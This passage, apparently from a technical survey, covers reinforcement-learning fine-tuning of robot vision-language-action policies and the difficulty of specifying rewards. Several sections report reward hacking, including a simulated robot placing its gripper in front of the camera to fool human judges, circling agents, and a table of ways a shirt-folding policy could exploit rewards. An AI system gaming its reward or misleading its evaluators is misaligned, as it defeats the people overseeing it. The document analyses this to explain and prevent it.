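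$$L_{\text{actor}} = -Q(x, A) + \beta\, \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert^2$$

where $Q$ is the critic's prediction. The first term favours movements with a high predicted reward, and the second keeps the actor close to the VLA's proposal. At first the critic's predictions are poor, so the actor could settle into copying the proposal. To prevent this, the researchers blank out the proposal in half the training examples.

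The critic learns by comparing its predictions at successive moments:

$$Q(x_t, A_t) \approx \text{reward during the chunk} + \gamma^{10}\, Q(x_{t+10}, A_{t+10})$$

The only reward is a 1 when a person marks the attempt as a success. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so earlier successes count for more and the robot learns to be quick as well as reliable. Chunks help because the reward is propagated back through the attempt one chunk at a time, and a 10-second attempt has 500 actions but only 50 chunks.

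The actor takes over only for the hardest part of a task, usually 5 to 20 seconds long, such as threading a zip tie through its slot. During training, a person decides when to switch from the VLA to the actor, marks the outcome, and can correct the robot when it goes wrong.

After 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task, the robot plugged in network cables and chargers about three times as fast as before. Its success rate at driving in a small screw rose from 20% to 65%. The tests of the hardest parts used 50 attempts per task. Success was lower when the robot had to do the whole task, because the VLA's earlier mistakes left the objects in more difficult positions.

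Half of the actor's network-cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The VLA would approach the port, retreat and try again, whereas the actor learned to press and wiggle the connector, which no demonstrator had done. Human-gated DAgger and DSRL (which chooses a flow model's starting noise) reached similar success rates but were slower.

Two methods that choose one action at a time failed to learn this task. One of them, HIL-SERL, was designed for 10 commands a second rather than 50, so its failure reflects the difficulty of choosing single actions at a high control rate more than a general weakness of the method. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image network halved the number of successes in a given time. Setting $\beta$ to zero hurt performance even more, which suggests that the small actor learns quickly because it starts from movements that nearly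 work.

Training takes longer than the total length of the robot data. In the cable test, an experiment of about 40 minutes produced five minutes of data on the insertion itself.

### EXPO-FT: thirty successes out of thirty

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO-FT*, also use a small network and a critic, but they keep training the VLA as well. They start with π0.5, fine-tuned on 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task. For every decision, the VLA proposes eight action chunks, the small network adds a limited correction $e_i$ to each, and the robot executes the one that the critic rates highest:

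$$A^* = \arg\max_{A \,\in\, \{A_1, \dots, A_8,\; A_1 + e_1, \dots, A_8 + e_8\}} Q(o_t, A)$$

The small network learns to make corrections that raise the critic's rating, while the VLA continues to train on its usual imitation loss. This setup avoids computing the likelihood of a flow-matching chunk or passing the critic's gradients through the VLA.

The eight tasks include flipping a toy egg, potting a pool ball, putting a flower in a bottle and plugging in a string of lights. During training, simple programs checked whether each attempt had succeeded, with over 95% accuracy. The program for the lights checked whether they came on, and the one for scooping sweets checked for sweet-coloured pixels in the scoop and then in the target container. In the final tests, a person judged the outcome.

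The robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on every task, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice data. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone averaged 20.5 successes out of 30, and human-gated DAgger averaged 22.1. On the pool shot, DAgger did worse than fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, with 14 successes against 23.

Thirty successes in a row do not establish perfect reliability. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{30}$. A 95% confidence interval excludes success rates that would produce it less than 2.5% of the time, so its lower end satisfies

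$$p^{30} = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.884$$

The interval for each task therefore runs from 88.4% to 100%, and a robot at the lower end would fail about once in nine attempts. All 240 attempts across the eight tasks succeeded, and the same calculation puts the average success rate above 98.4%. Both intervals apply only to the objects and range of starting positions tested.

The 19 minutes cover little more than the time the robot spends moving. For example, the egg task has 10,000 training steps, which take about 17 minutes at 10 commands a second, and the reported time is 18 minutes. Recording demonstrations, resetting the scene and waiting for the networks to update take extra time. A person also corrected the robot, often at first and hardly at all by the end.

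These corrections save robot time but may not be essential. Without them, the method still reached 30 out of 30 in a further test, after substantially more practice. The method also reached 30 out of 30, although more slowly, when the VLA started with random weights. The demonstrations and corrections probably gave this untrained model its first successes to learn from. The method did not reach 30 out of 30 in the same practice time when the pre-trained VLA was frozen. Dong and colleagues ran these comparisons on only one or two tasks, so the results provide little evidence on whether longer tasks would need pre-training.

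### SOP: one learner for many robots

These quick methods produce a specialist in one short task. *SOP* instead improves a single policy on several tasks at once, using ten two-armed robots and a learner in the cloud:

1. Each robot attempts its task with the latest policy, and a person can take over.
2. When the attempt ends, the robot uploads the recording.
3. The learner trains on a mixture of new recordings and stored demonstrations, with equal weight for each task.
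4. After every 25 training steps, the learner sends out new weights, and each robot switches to them between attempts.

New weights usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, so a correction on one robot can soon help the others. The learner updates the vision components and the action expert but leaves the language model frozen, which keeps each update to about 780 megabytes. Within each task, the learner samples new recordings more often when the policy predicts them badly, but keeps their share between 20% and 80%.

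The system works with either human-gated DAgger or RECAP. With DAgger, the training signal is the operators' corrections. After three hours, one policy succeeded 94% of the time at restocking groceries, 96% at folding T-shirts and 98% at assembling boxes. RECAP did worse, especially on groceries, which the developers attribute to the difficulty of learning a value function for so many objects. They also kept the value function fixed while the policy changed, which may have hurt RECAP's results further.

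Another test compared online practice with more demonstrations. For a model trained on half the available data, 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised grocery success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online practice raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Even if four robots practised throughout, that is only 12 robot-hours. Practice may have helped more because ordinary demonstrations contain few of the policy's own mistakes.

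The developers also varied the number of robots on the grocery tasks:

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% success | Total robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 4.8 hours |

Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one, although the paper describes the speed-up as nearly linear. A linear speed-up would have cut the time to 43 minutes. The four robots also used 65% more robot time in total. The larger fleet produced a good policy sooner, but the policy improved less per hour of robot time, possibly because several robots make the same mistake before the next update arrives.

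*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses up to 96 robots and needs no additional expert actions. It holds the practice time per robot fixed, so a larger fleet also collects more data. The comparison therefore tests whether more fleet experience produces a better policy, not whether 96 robots learn as much in one hour as one robot does in 96 hours.

### Reinforcement learning across a fleet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, use a similar arrangement with 16 robots, but train a critic so that the policy can also learn from failed attempts. The reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. One policy learns four grocery tasks and four longer ones: making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes. The longer tasks typically take three to five minutes, so the reward comes only after thousands of actions.

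To train the critic, the researchers need an estimate of how good each next situation is. The average over all recorded actions can be too low, since a better policy would avoid the bad ones. But if they took the highest rating over all possible actions, they might pick an action that nobody has tried and that the critic overrates. They therefore train a model to predict the spread of ratings among recorded actions, and use the rating at a chosen point in that spread, called the quantile $\tau$:

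$$Q(o_t, A_t) \approx \text{reward during the chunk} + \gamma^H\, \text{quantile}_\tau\big(V(o_{t+H})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the predicted distribution of ratings rather than a single value. If 40% of the recorded actions in a situation are rated 0.2 and 60% are rated 0.9, the average is 0.62, but the quantile at $\tau = 0.5$ is 0.9. The software lowers $\tau$ where the predicted distribution is wide, to avoid relying on an uncertain high rating.

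Wang and colleagues argue that this preserves rare successes, which an average would blur. However, $\tau$ averaged only 0.52 when they trained on stored data. If 30% of the actions were rated 0.9 and the rest 0.2, a quantile near the middle would be 0.2, below the average of 0.41. The method does seem to work, but perhaps for some other reason. On the long tasks, the policy scored 0.91 with the predicted spread and 0.78 with a single-number estimate.

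The policy then shifts towards actions with higher ratings:

$$\pi^*(A \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid o)\, \exp\big(Q(o, A)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy trained on demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets how far the new policy may move from it. If two equally common movements have ratings of 0.9 and 0.7 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the first becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the second. To reach this target with a flow-matching model, the researchers calculate how a small change to the finished chunk would raise its rating and turn the result into a correction for each flow-matching step. During practice on the robots, only the action expert and the critic's networks change.

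Training starts with stored demonstrations, earlier attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. The fleet then practises for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data.

| Training | Grocery tasks, success rate | Long tasks, average step score |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.77 |
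| The new method, stored data only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| The new method, with fleet practice | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average success rate of 95% over all eight tasks combines two measures. A grocery attempt counts as either a success or a failure. On the long tasks, each step earns 1 point if done perfectly, half a point if it was imperfect or needed one retry, and nothing if it failed. A robot that does five of six steps perfectly and fails the other scores 0.83, even if that failure means no drink is served. The share of long attempts without any failed step could be well below 91%.

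The largest gain is still on the long tasks, where an early mistake may not matter until minutes later. On groceries, every method that went beyond demonstrations scored at least 0.95, so the critic had little room to help. DAgger may have done so well in *SOP* because operators could often correct a mistake soon after it happened. In both systems, people still take over when necessary and judge outcomes. Wang and colleagues also say that their method does not explicitly account for safety, which matters more if robots are to learn while working among people.

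### HELP: cutting attempts into useful parts

As fleets grow, people's time becomes scarcer than the robots' time. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises the work so that two people can supervise twelve robots. One stays at a remote-control station and takes over when needed. The other walks among the robots, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes. Because the second person sees many attempts side by side, they notice which mistakes recur and can set up the situations where the policy needs more practice.

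The attempts still need sorting. Suppose a robot drops a cup, hovers for ten seconds, picks the cup up again and puts it on the shelf. Labeling the whole attempt a success would teach the policy to imitate the drop and the delay, but discarding it would lose a useful recovery. Twelve robots produce far more video than two people could edit by hand to remove the mistakes.

Zhai and colleagues use a trained model called VLAC-CUT to divide each autonomous attempt into four kinds of segment: progress, idling, actions that lead to failure, and recovery. This judgement about each part of an attempt is the training signal. The policy learns by ordinary imitation from the useful segments and the operators' corrections. Separate models estimate when a robot needs help and when it has finished.

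On four real tasks, the final policies succeeded 80% to 95% of the time, and throughput was 1.7 to 4.2 times that of the starting model. With the same amount of human correction data, adding the selected segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as with corrections alone.

This saves human labour only if the automatic cuts are accurate enough. If the model labels a failure as progress, the policy learns to imitate the failure. People still have to reset the objects, and one remote operator could not keep up if twelve robots needed help at once.

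### Rollback: keeping the action that a person replaced

An operator's correction also provides information about the behaviour it replaces. Ordinary human-gated DAgger imitates only the correction. Rollback, a collection method in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, also keeps the segment of the policy's own behaviour that the correction replaced, and uses both to train the policy. This step needs neither a value function nor advantage labels.

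For example, if the gripper was about to close beside a cup, the policy's poor approach and the operator's better one form a pair. RECAP would estimate the advantage of the policy's approach with a value function, which can be wrong. Here, the operator's decision to step in directly indicates which approach is better. The developers call the training method CFG-DAgger, after the classifier-free guidance that RECAP can also use. The name suggests that the policy learns the two behaviours under different conditions and then favours the corrected one.

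These pairs exist only where an operator intervened, so the robot learns nothing about alternatives during the rest of the attempt. The method also assumes that the operator's action was better than the policy's. This is reasonable when the operator prevents a clear failure, but less certain when the policy was merely moving in an unfamiliar way. A policy trained like this would never have discovered the wiggling insertion from *RL Token* if the operator had corrected it each time.

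### Quality labels in a general model

All these methods require the robot to practise the tasks it will do. A general model might not need this practice if its main training included good and bad attempts at many tasks, labelled as such. RECAP already adds advantage labels during pre-training, but π\*0.6 still had to practise each task.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) call their model a steerable generalist. They train it on good and bad episodes labelled by quality and speed. As with RECAP, the labels let the model learn from slow or clumsy attempts without treating them as the goal, and a user can then prompt it for fast, high-quality work. The labels are used in ordinary training, so they require no critic and no updates on the robot. Speed is easy to label from the length of the recording, but a person or an automatic grader has to rate quality.

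A label for a whole episode is coarser than RECAP's labels, which can change during an attempt. As with GRPO, a good grasp in a slow episode gets the same label as the delay that followed it.

Whether such labels can replace reinforcement learning on each task depends on where the good episodes come from. Suppose people take at least 100 seconds to make an espresso by remote control, while a specialist model tuned by reinforcement learning takes 60. A general model trained only on the human recordings has no 60-second example to imitate, although it might combine the quickest parts of several recordings. If its training data includes the specialist's attempts, then when asked for a fast espresso it may simply reproduce what the specialist learned through reinforcement learning.

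Developers already transfer skills this way on purpose. In RLDG, a method that *SOP* describes, researchers train a specialist for each task by reinforcement learning, then train a general policy to imitate the specialists' best attempts. If the general model matched the specialists, it would show that one network can hold their skills, but not that the skills could have arisen without reinforcement learning. To test that, developers would have to retrain the general model without the specialists' recordings and compare the two versions on the same tasks.

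Even a model that depended on such data could save its users a lot of work. The developer would run reinforcement learning once for each common task, and a café that bought the robot would not have to repeat it. For a task that no specialist had practised, the model would have to rely on what it had learned from other tasks, and the data would still not include its own mistakes on that task.

The grocery tests in *SOP* suggest that these missing mistakes matter, since a few hours of practice helped far more than 80 hours of extra demonstrations. More initial training data also led to better policies after practice, so the two kinds of experience complement each other. Practice doesn't have to produce a specialist, since the same policy made tea and restocked a freezer in the fleet that Wang and colleagues trained.

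## Why the reward for a physical task is hard to specify

A program can check a language model's arithmetic or code because the result is already inside the computer. When a robot folds a shirt, the result is outside the computer, which has camera images, joint angles and perhaps a force reading, but no variable that records whether the shirt is folded.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks whose reward is hard to specify. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor data, and it is unclear how to write a suitable one. A simple approximation often leads to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises the measured reward without doing the intended task. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on real robots still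 relies mostly on people labelling attempts by hand or on brittle reward formulas tuned by trial and error.

Success criteria that work well for testing a policy can be poor rewards. In *LA4VLA* (2026), a real robot has to press whichever of four buttons the instruction names, and an attempt succeeds if it does so at least once within the time limit. A robot that pressed all four in that time would also succeed. This hardly matters when comparing policies that imitate demonstrations of pressing one button. But if the same criterion were the reward, a policy could learn to earn it by pressing every button, whatever the instruction.

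### Five rewards for folding a shirt

Suppose a developer starts with the simplest reward for folding a shirt and adds a term whenever the policy finds a way around it.

| Reward | What a policy could exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 if the shirt ends up as a small rectangle in the camera image | Bunch the shirt up and tuck the loose parts underneath |
| The same, minus a charge for every second | Fling the shirt roughly into shape, leaving creases |
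| The same, plus a score for straight edges and a smooth top | Stretch the cloth until it looks smooth, and hide creases in the lower layers |
| The same, minus a penalty for high gripper force | Snag the cloth on something sharp, which takes little force |
| The same, minus a penalty for any other change in the scene | Push a cup out of the camera's view, or leave the shirt alone if the penalty is large |

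Each new term uses something measurable instead of what the developer cares about, such as force instead of damage. The last term can also penalise the robot for something it did not do, such as when a person picks up their own cup.

The developer also has to decide how much each term counts. Take the reward

$$R = \text{success} + w \cdot \text{neatness} - 0.002 \cdot \text{seconds}$$

where success is 1 or 0 and neatness runs from 0 to 1. A careful fold takes 100 seconds and scores 0.9 for neatness, while a hasty one takes 40 seconds and scores 0.5. With $w = 0.2$, the careful fold earns 0.98 and the hasty one 1.02, so training favours haste. With $w = 0.5$, they earn 1.25 and 1.17, and training favours care. The preference changes at $w = 0.3$, and the developer may find out only by watching the trained robot. RECAP's penalty for failure involves a similar choice between speed and reliability.

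### One reward at the end or many along the way

A *sparse* reward, such as 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, is relatively hard to exploit because the policy gets no reward until it passes the final check. But it doesn't identify which actions deserve credit for the result, which is a severe problem for a three-minute fold with 9,000 actions.

A policy may never earn such a reward, as SimpleVLA-RL's test without demonstrations showed. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) tested two standard algorithms on a simulated robot hand. When rewarded only for completing the task, they mostly failed, except at turning an object within the hand.

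*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With added rewards for intermediate stages, the arm learned the full task in under 10 million steps. When attempts also started from situations reached in successful ones, 1 million steps were enough, because many attempts then began close to the goal and the arm reached it more often.

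Developers can also keep a single reward at the end but give partial credit. Lee and colleagues trained a VLM to predict three kinds of score from videos of simulated attempts: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used each score as the reward for improving a policy. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the predicted success or failure worked much worse. One possible reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success reverses a yes-or-no reward but may change a five-point reward by only one point. They chose the five-point scale because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous one.

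A *dense* reward scores the steps along the way. It guides learning much better, but the policy may learn to collect the intermediate rewards instead of finishing the task. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

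In a simplified version of the problem, every step loses 1 point, a step towards the goal also earns 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. A step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1, so the two together gain 1. Without a time limit, going back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. A robot rewarded for each sleeve it folds could likewise fold and unfold the same sleeve repeatedly.

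### Shaping that leaves the goal unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add intermediate rewards without creating such loops. The developer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how far along the task is in state $s$. When the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

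where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 3 extra, but a step back now loses 3 extra. Going back and forth earns nothing from the potential and costs 2 for the two steps.

Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

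If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the robot did. They therefore lower the expected total for every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward can change the best policy in some task.

To preserve the original ranking of policies, the last step must subtract the potential the robot has built up. Suppose the potential is the fraction of the folding that is done, and success earns a reward of 1. One policy always stops at 80%, while another finishes 30% of the time and otherwise leaves the shirt unfolded. Their average rewards should be 0 and 0.3. If the robot keeps the potential, the averages become 0.8 and 0.6, because finishing then earns 1 for success and 1 for potential. Training therefore favours the policy that never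 finishes.

The ideal potential is the value function of the best possible policy. With this potential, the best action in any state earns zero on average, and any worse action immediately earns less. RECAP's advantage has the same form, but it uses the value of the policies that produced its data, because nobody knows the best policy's value before finding that policy.

In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid, and its distance to the goal gives a good estimate of the ideal potential. Folding a shirt has no such obvious measure of distance to the goal. A badly folded shirt may look nearly finished but be further from done than an untouched one, because the robot has to unfold it first.

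A poor potential can make the best policy much harder to find, but it does not change which policy is best. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler intermediate rewards, which do not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Progress and history

One image is often not enough to measure progress. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick and place several objects. The first and second picks can look almost the same, although the task is further along at the second.

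Progress on a task is hard to reward when the current observation doesn't show which steps are done. In a grid task used by Ng and colleagues, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order. The agent's position alone did not show how much remained, so they added the flags collected so far to the state. A camera image doesn't include such a record. If a robot folds a shirt in half, the image from above may not show whether it tucked the sleeves in first.

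Elapsed time is an unreliable measure of task progress, although many methods treat later images in a successful demonstration as closer to completion. Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot can spend a long time aligning a part and then complete a large step in an instant. It can also undo earlier work, and a measure based on elapsed time would still increase.

### Rewards met in the wrong way

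In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts from video. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem for that task by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. The failure shows that human judges can mistake a failed attempt for a success when their view is poor.

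Even when a simulator gives exact positions, a reward can fail to specify the task. Popov and colleagues gave a reward for grasping when the brick was above the table. To compute such a reward, a developer has to choose a point on the brick at which to measure its height. If that point were on the underside, the policy could earn the reward by turning the brick over without picking it up.

The VLA that learned to push a can instead of carrying it also earned its reward in an unplanned way, though harmlessly. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer recent failure, in which a single-task diffusion policy was trained with a learned reward model to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who tracked only the success rate, but failures in which the policy opened a different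 drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance. On a real robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with the learned reward.

### Human judgement

People can recognise a well-folded shirt without being able to write a formula for it. Marking each attempt once, as in RECAP, takes little time compared with the attempt itself, but a person would have to make 600 judgements to mark every second of a ten-minute box assembly. People notice details such as an unstable grasp, but Zhang and colleagues say detailed labelling is expensive and subjective, especially when a task can be done in several good ways.

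Christiano and colleagues reduced the work by training a reward model on comparisons. A person watches two clips of one or two seconds and chooses the better one. The reward model predicts this choice with the Bradley-Terry formula that RoboArena uses to rank policies, with the total predicted reward over each clip in place of a policy's ability. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of these random answers pick the worse clip, so the predicted chance of that choice never falls below 5%. This keeps a few careless answers from distorting the reward too much.

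The policy trains on the predicted reward while people keep comparing new clips. If the policy learns a behaviour that the reward model scores too highly, later comparisons can correct the score.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. On simulated movement tasks, training on that many worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

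In the best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers then spent two hours writing their own reward:

$$r = \text{backward rotation} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward slide})$$

Here "effort" means the motor commands multiplied by the joint speeds. The robot did flip with this reward, but OpenAI found the result much less elegant. The comparisons reduced the human time needed but not the amount of practice. The policy needed about 70 hours of simulated experience, which a real robot would have to gather in real time.

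### Sensors and code written by language models

Developers can add sensors to a scene to measure what the robot's cameras miss. Popov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two real robots learned in about two hours to pull open a door with a hook. The reward combined the distance from the hook to the handle with how far the door was from the desired angle. Both quantities are easy to define and change smoothly, so a dense reward worked well. For a shirt, someone might have to attach markers to the collar and sleeves, and the reward would work only for marked shirts.

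EXPO-FT's success checks, such as the one for the string of lights, needed less equipment. They suit tasks with a simple visible result, but a developer still has to write a check for each task.

Language models can do some of the work of writing reward programs. Text2Reward generates a program from a written task description, and Eureka also revises its programs using feedback from training policies on them. People can easily read and change these programs. Zhang and colleagues consider them most useful when a task splits into clear steps and a simulator provides object positions.

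A language model could easily write a reward for folding a real shirt, such as "give 1 point if the sleeves are within 2 cm of the centre line", but the robot would still have to find the sleeves in its camera images. Code that works as written can still give the wrong reward, for example if it ignores whether the cloth is torn. Choosing between reward programs requires a separate measure of success, because a program that is easy to exploit will give high scores even when the shirt is badly folded.

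### Likeness to a demonstration

A reward that compares the policy's actions with a demonstration needs neither a success check nor a robot. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, call their version LifeLong-RFT. For each recorded moment, the VLA proposes eight action chunks as FAST tokens. The software scores each one against the demonstrator's chunk, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring proposals more likely. The reward is

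$$r = 0.7\,M + 0.3\,D + 0.1\,F$$

where $M$ is the share of tokens that match the demonstration position by position and $F$ is 1 if the tokens form a valid chunk. $D$ measures how close the resulting movement is:

$$D = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(0.8\,e^{-5 d_t} + 0.2\,g_t\big)$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk, $d_t$ is the average difference between the proposed and demonstrated positions (on a normalised scale), and $g_t$ is 1 if the gripper state matches. If every action has the right gripper state and a difference of 0.1, $D$ is 0.69.

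The method raised LIBERO success to 95.6%, from 91.8% with ordinary supervised training. On a real robot, success rose from 78.8% to 87.5%, but with only 80 attempts per model, the increase could be due to chance. The method helped most with remembering earlier tasks. When the model learned LIBERO's goal tasks in sequence, it lost an average of 3.1 points on earlier tasks, compared with 25.2 under supervised training. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that training on the policy's own outputs reduces forgetting.

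Without the closeness term, average success on LIBERO fell to 4.7%, so counting matching tokens was not enough. The term gives partial credit for small errors, which the usual cross-entropy loss does not.

But this reward has the same limits as imitation, because it does not measure the outcome. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly always earns the maximum of 1.1, even if it copies a mistake.

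### Safety constraints

Safety can be part of the reward, as in the penalty for high gripper force, or a separate limit. Work on safety constraints for VLAs, such as SafeVLA, gives unsafe behaviour a cost of its own. In the standard form of constrained reinforcement learning, the policy should

$$\text{maximise } \bar{R}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{C}(\theta) \le d$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward, $\bar{C}$ is the average cost per attempt and $d$ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Training can enforce the limit with a penalty that rises while the average cost is too high and falls when it is below the limit.

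*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates the tension between safety and usefulness with a simulated robot that has to fetch a houseplant standing beside a book. It compares three ways of choosing the actions of a VLA:

| Method | Result | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Picked up the book | 19 |
| RCD | Picked up nothing | 3 |
| VICS-G | Picked up the houseplant | 12 |

The attempt that achieved nothing had the lowest cost. Suppose success earned 1 point and each unit of cost subtracted 0.05. Fetching the plant would then score 0.4 and picking up nothing −0.15. If the penalty were above about 0.11 per unit, picking up nothing would score higher. If cost were limited instead, a limit of 15 would allow the successful attempt and a limit of 10 would not. This single example does not establish which method is safer in general.

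Damage also has to be measured before the reward can penalize it. A simulator can count collisions exactly, but a real robot may have only its cameras and force readings to detect that it has cracked a cup or stretched a collar.

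## Vision-language models as reward models

A VLM can take a video of a rollout and the written instruction as input, so developers have begun to use VLMs as reward models. The VLM produces a numerical score from frames sampled from the video. It can score the rollout once at the end, either as a success or failure or out of five, or repeatedly during the attempt to provide a progress reward. Neither method requires extra sensors or a new reward program for each task.

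Reward models differ in where the number comes from, and each method rests on its own assumption about what progress looks like.

### The probability of "true"

The simplest method uses a VLM without further training. Generative Value Learning (GVL) prompts the model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. It shuffles the frames first so that the model can't just give each one a higher percentage than the last. This works moderately well with Google's Gemini but poorly with open models.

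Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understand the video well enough but are bad at writing numbers. They therefore show the model a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability that the next token is "True". For the frames $o_{1:t}$ seen so far and the instruction $\ell$, the score is

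$$r_t = \log p_\theta(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t}, \ell)$$

Suppose this probability is 0.001 at the start, 0.02 halfway through and 0.5 at the end, so its logarithms are −6.9, −3.9 and −0.7. To draw a progress curve, the researchers rescale each attempt so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which puts the halfway point at 0.48. But a failed attempt whose probability rose only from 0.001 to 0.01 would also end at 1. Rescaling also requires scores from the whole attempt, so only the raw score can serve as a reward while the robot is working.

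Chen and colleagues compared their method, TOPReward, with GVL on 497 successful recordings of 113 real tasks. They measured how well each method's scores matched the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached 0.94 and GVL 0.32. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different set of recordings, TOPReward reached 0.43 and GVL 0.57. Chen and colleagues suspect that Gemini's interface lowered TOPReward's result, because it wraps every prompt in a chat format and chat formats also hurt TOPReward on open models.

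A score based only on elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test, regardless of what the video shows. The researchers therefore also scored videos against the wrong instructions, and report that TOPReward's scores depend on the instruction. They then used increases in the score to weight demonstrations for imitation, much as AWR uses advantages. In the best case, a small robot arm succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts instead of 7 of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

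The method assumes that the model's confidence that a task is finished rises steadily as the task advances. But with a shirt, a VLM's confidence could be equally low after one sleeve and after two. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe such scores as a semantic prior rather than a calibrated measure of progress.

### The order of frames in a demonstration

Developers can also train a reward model on demonstrations, using time as the label. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a small network to predict what fraction of a successful video has gone by:

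$$L(\psi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R_\psi(o_{1:t}, \ell) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_\psi(o'_{1:t}, \ell)^2$$

Here $R_\psi$ is the predicted progress and $T$ is the number of frames, so frame 60 of 100 has the label 0.6. The second sum pairs the instruction with an unrelated video $o'$, for which the correct progress is always 0. The network could fit the progress labels by counting frames, so the researchers mark the position of the first frame only.

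Successful demonstrations contain few setbacks, so a model trained only on them may give high scores to failures. ReWiND makes artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. For example, a recording of a robot grasping a cup then looks like the robot grasped the cup and let it go. If a 100-frame video runs forward to frame 60 and then back by 20 frames, the progress label rises to 0.60 and falls to 0.40.

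Some reversed videos are physically impossible, such as water rising back into a jug. ReWiND argues that these do no harm because the model will never be given such a video in use. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious problem that reversed successes may not resemble real mistakes. A reversed grasp lowers the cup gently to where it stood, whereas a cup that slips may fall over and roll away.

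ReWiND needs only about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 training tasks, supplemented by public robot data. Its developers report that policies trained with its rewards were twice as successful on new simulated tasks as those trained with competing methods, and that the rewards improved policies for a real two-armed robot fivefold. But a person still marked each success while the robot practised, so ReWiND added intermediate rewards to human judgement rather than replacing it. The developers considered detecting success with a threshold on predicted progress, but the range of scores differed too much between tasks.

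### Comparing two attempts

A failed attempt has no obvious progress labels, since the robot may advance, stall and lose ground. It is much easier to say that it was worse than a successful one. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, use this to learn from failures that other methods discard. They train a 4-billion-parameter VLM on a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

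The progress loss uses time labels like ReWiND's on demonstrations, and the success loss teaches the model to recognise the final frame. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better. The researchers make these pairs without asking people for new judgements:

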